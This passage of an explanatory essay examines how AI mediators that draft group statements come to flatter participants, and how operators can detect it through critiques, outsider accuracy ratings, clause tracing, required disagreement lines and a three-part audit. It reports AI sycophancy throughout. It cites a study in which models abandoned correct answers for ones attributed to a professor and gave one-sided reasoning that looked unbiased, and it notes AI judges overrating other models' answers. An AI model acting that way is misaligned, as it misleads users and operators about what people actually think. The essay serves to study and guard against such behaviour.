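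Critiques are probably better at removing flattery of one side than flattery of the whole group. Amira might complain about the praise for Derek and Joan's "wisdom and long experience", and Derek might complain that the statement misused his phrase. Nobody has much reason to complain about "a thoughtful group who care about fairness", so compliments like that may remain after a round of critiques.

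Researchers could check whether the critiques corrected the text by showing outsiders the initial and revised statements alongside the original opinions. If the critiques did correct it, the outsiders should also find the revision more accurate. If only the participants prefer the revision, the system may have learned to please them better. Tessler and colleagues' 155 outside raters saw no revised statements, so their ratings can't show which happened.

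Critiques also take effort, and people rarely make corrections unless asked. On *Habermolt*, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on users' behalf, people can edit anything their agent has written. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran had ever revised an opinion, although a weekly email invited them to review their agent's actions. Participants' silence is therefore poor evidence that a statement represents them.

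### Ratings from people outside the group

Outsiders can judge a statement's accuracy without enjoying its compliments. An operator could ask them to read the opinions and rate how faithfully each draft reports them, train a model to predict those ratings, and select drafts by

predicted approval + λ × predicted accuracy

where λ is the number of points of approval that a point of accuracy is worth. Suppose a flattering line adds one point of approval and takes half a point off accuracy. The system will then reject the line only if λ is greater than 2. If the line leaves accuracy unchanged, no value of λ will remove it. The outsiders would therefore need a separate question about whether the opinions support everything the statement says about the participants.

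The operator could instead let only accurate drafts into the election. Approval would still favour clear prose and workable compromises. This seems safer than adding accuracy and approval scores together, because a draft that misrepresented Joan couldn't win by being very pleasing.

The main drawback is how much raters have to read. Five opinions of average length and a statement come to about 450 words, which takes a couple of minutes. A thousand opinions would be 65,000 words, so raters would have to work from samples and might miss a rare view. Using a language model as the judge would take less effort, but *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* advises against it for questions of fair representation. It cites a study of mental health advice in which AI judges consistently overrated other models' answers.

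### Tracing each line to its source

The same paper proposes a system that links every clause of a statement to the opinions behind it. A model first scores how closely each clause matches each opinion. The system then rewrites the clause without a given opinion to test whether that opinion influenced it. Participants can look up what their contribution affected, challenge up to three clauses per round (or more if their view is underrepresented), and request alternative wording.

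Tracing should work well against invented praise, because "wisdom and long experience" would have no convincing source in what Derek or Joan wrote. It should work less well against mirroring. The line about Derek's dad does come from Derek's opinion, and it would probably disappear if the system removed that opinion. The line would therefore pass both checks, even though the statement reverses his argument. Only someone who read the two texts together would notice, and Derek is the person most likely to do so.

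These are predictions, because the paper proposes a design and reports no experimental results. It estimates that the removal tests would add 50 to 60 per cent to the cost of tracing by similarity alone. For 50,000 participants, the whole process would cost about $800 in computing, but the removal tests would take 18 hours and human review at least another 24. Tracing also conflicts with one advantage of caucus mediation, because Grace may write less frankly about her shop's finances if her neighbours can trace a clause back to her.

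Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that participants could see and correct the reward model's predictions of their preferences. This would help someone whose views the model had misread. But a model that better predicts what a participant likes also better predicts which compliments they like, so these corrections wouldn't necessarily reduce flattery.

### Stating the disagreement

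*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* would also require every statement to include a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict. For the voting age, the line might read, "Three of us would lower the age to 16 and two would not, mainly because we disagree about whether 16-year-olds would make up their own minds." The group would then see the split even if the rest of the statement complimented them.

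The requirement gets around the unanimity limit, because participants can't vote for a draft that leaves the line out. But they can still choose the most soothing version of it, such as "We have different perspectives on timing." The rule should therefore require the mediator to state in that line what each side wants and why.

Reducing flattery would probably lower approval somewhat. The closest evidence is mixed, and it concerns specific proposals rather than disagreements. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of writing a group statement, using data from ten of its deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' views, compared with a standard statement, and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

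| Method | Wins against the standard statement: first judge | Second judge | Actionability out of 5: first judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank the drafts | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

*Habermolt* concludes that statements that feel close to everyone's views tend to become generic, while specific ones lose some support. The first judge's scores fit that conclusion well, but the second judge's scores showed only a small loss. People might react differently from either judge.

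A statement that records a disagreement leaves someone else to settle it. Lazar and Manuali (2024) would probably consider this an advantage. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, they argue that language models could strengthen informal public debate but should stay out of formal democratic decisions, where people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures. Keeping the decision separate from the statement would limit the harm flattery can do, though it wouldn't make the statement less flattering. Derek could still vote against lowering the age after endorsing a pleasant text about it.

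### Reasoning before answering

An operator could also have the model reason through the opinions before it writes. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions with right answers and a similar number without them. They asked each question neutrally, then added a hint that the user or a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one attributed to the professor.

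| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, most of them substantially, but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six gave way more often on questions without a right answer, the kind that most divided groups discuss.

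When a model reasoned and still adopted the suggested answer, its reasoning could make that answer seem better supported than it was. On factual questions, models often argued for one answer and then abruptly switched to the suggested one, and they sometimes invented facts or made calculation errors. On questions without a right answer, they mostly listed the advantages of the suggested view and ignored the drawbacks. This reasoning looked much the same as unbiased reasoning in length, sentence structure and tone, so these features wouldn't reveal the problem.

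One-sided reasoning would be particularly harmful in a mediator. A model could give three good reasons for lowering the voting age, mention none against, and present its statement as carefully reasoned. An operator who read the reasoning might then trust the statement more than they should. The models in the study are old, and each answered a single question from one person, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to group statements. Reasoning is still worth trying because it takes only some extra computing and time, but the operator should test the final statements rather than treat the reasoning as proof of fairness.

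### An audit for operators

An operator can look for flattery without knowing how the system works inside. A feature of a statement could reasonably count as flattery if it meets two conditions. First, it raises participants' approval without helping outsiders say who thinks what and why. Second, it either lacks support in the participants' opinions or changes to suit the reader or the larger side. Three comparisons would provide the evidence.

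An operator can test for flattery by changing which side is the majority. Suppose the operator collects three opinions for lowering the voting age and three against. The system writes one set of statements with a supporter left out and another with an opponent left out. The operator varies who is left out, shuffles the order of the opinions, and repeats the test on many questions. The recommendation may reasonably move with the majority, but praise for people's characters shouldn't. If 40 per cent of statements call the supporters caring when there are three of them, but only 10 per cent do when there are two, the system is flattering the larger side. A change of framing is harder to interpret, because more people in the group now see the issue that way. It should count as flattery only if outside readers also become worse at explaining the smaller side's reasons.

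**The operator can compare private messages with the joint text.** The system writes to Nadia alone, to Grace alone, and to both together, using the same opinions each time. The messages can differ in emphasis, since Grace may need more detail about deliveries. The system fails if it tells each woman that her side is more reasonable, or if it tells Nadia that most residents want the street closed and Grace that most want to keep the cars. Praise that appears only in a private message is a weaker sign of flattery, and the operator should check whether the reader's opinion supports it.

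**The operator can compare participants' approval with outsiders' accuracy ratings.** For each group, the operator selects the winning draft and a random losing draft. Participants rate how much they endorse each one, and outsiders who have read the participants' opinions rate its accuracy.

| Winner's approval | Winner's accuracy | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Selection is finding better statements, though they may also be more flattering |
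| Higher | About the same | Flattery or better writing |
| Higher | Lower | Selection is pleasing participants at the expense of accuracy |

The operator can separate the effect of flattery from that of better writing by deleting the compliments from the winning drafts and repeating the ratings with outsiders and with new groups that hold similar opinions. The paraphrase experiment does the same for borrowed phrases.

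A finding of no difference is informative only if the audit had enough participants to detect one. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* calculates that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 64 people per version. A compliment may well have half that effect. Detecting it would take about four times as many people, and more still because members of a group all rate the same text. The paper puts the cost of a study with 750 participants at $11,000 to $15,000, which is affordable for a national citizens' assembly but not for a residents' association. A developer could audit each new release of the system once and publish the results, so that small groups wouldn't have to run their own audits.

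Comparing the losing drafts with the winners also shows what to fix. If the losing drafts contain as many compliments, the flattery comes from the generator, and the operator should change its instructions or training. If the compliments are mostly in the winners, new instructions may help for a while, but the election will keep favouring drafts that still contain compliments.
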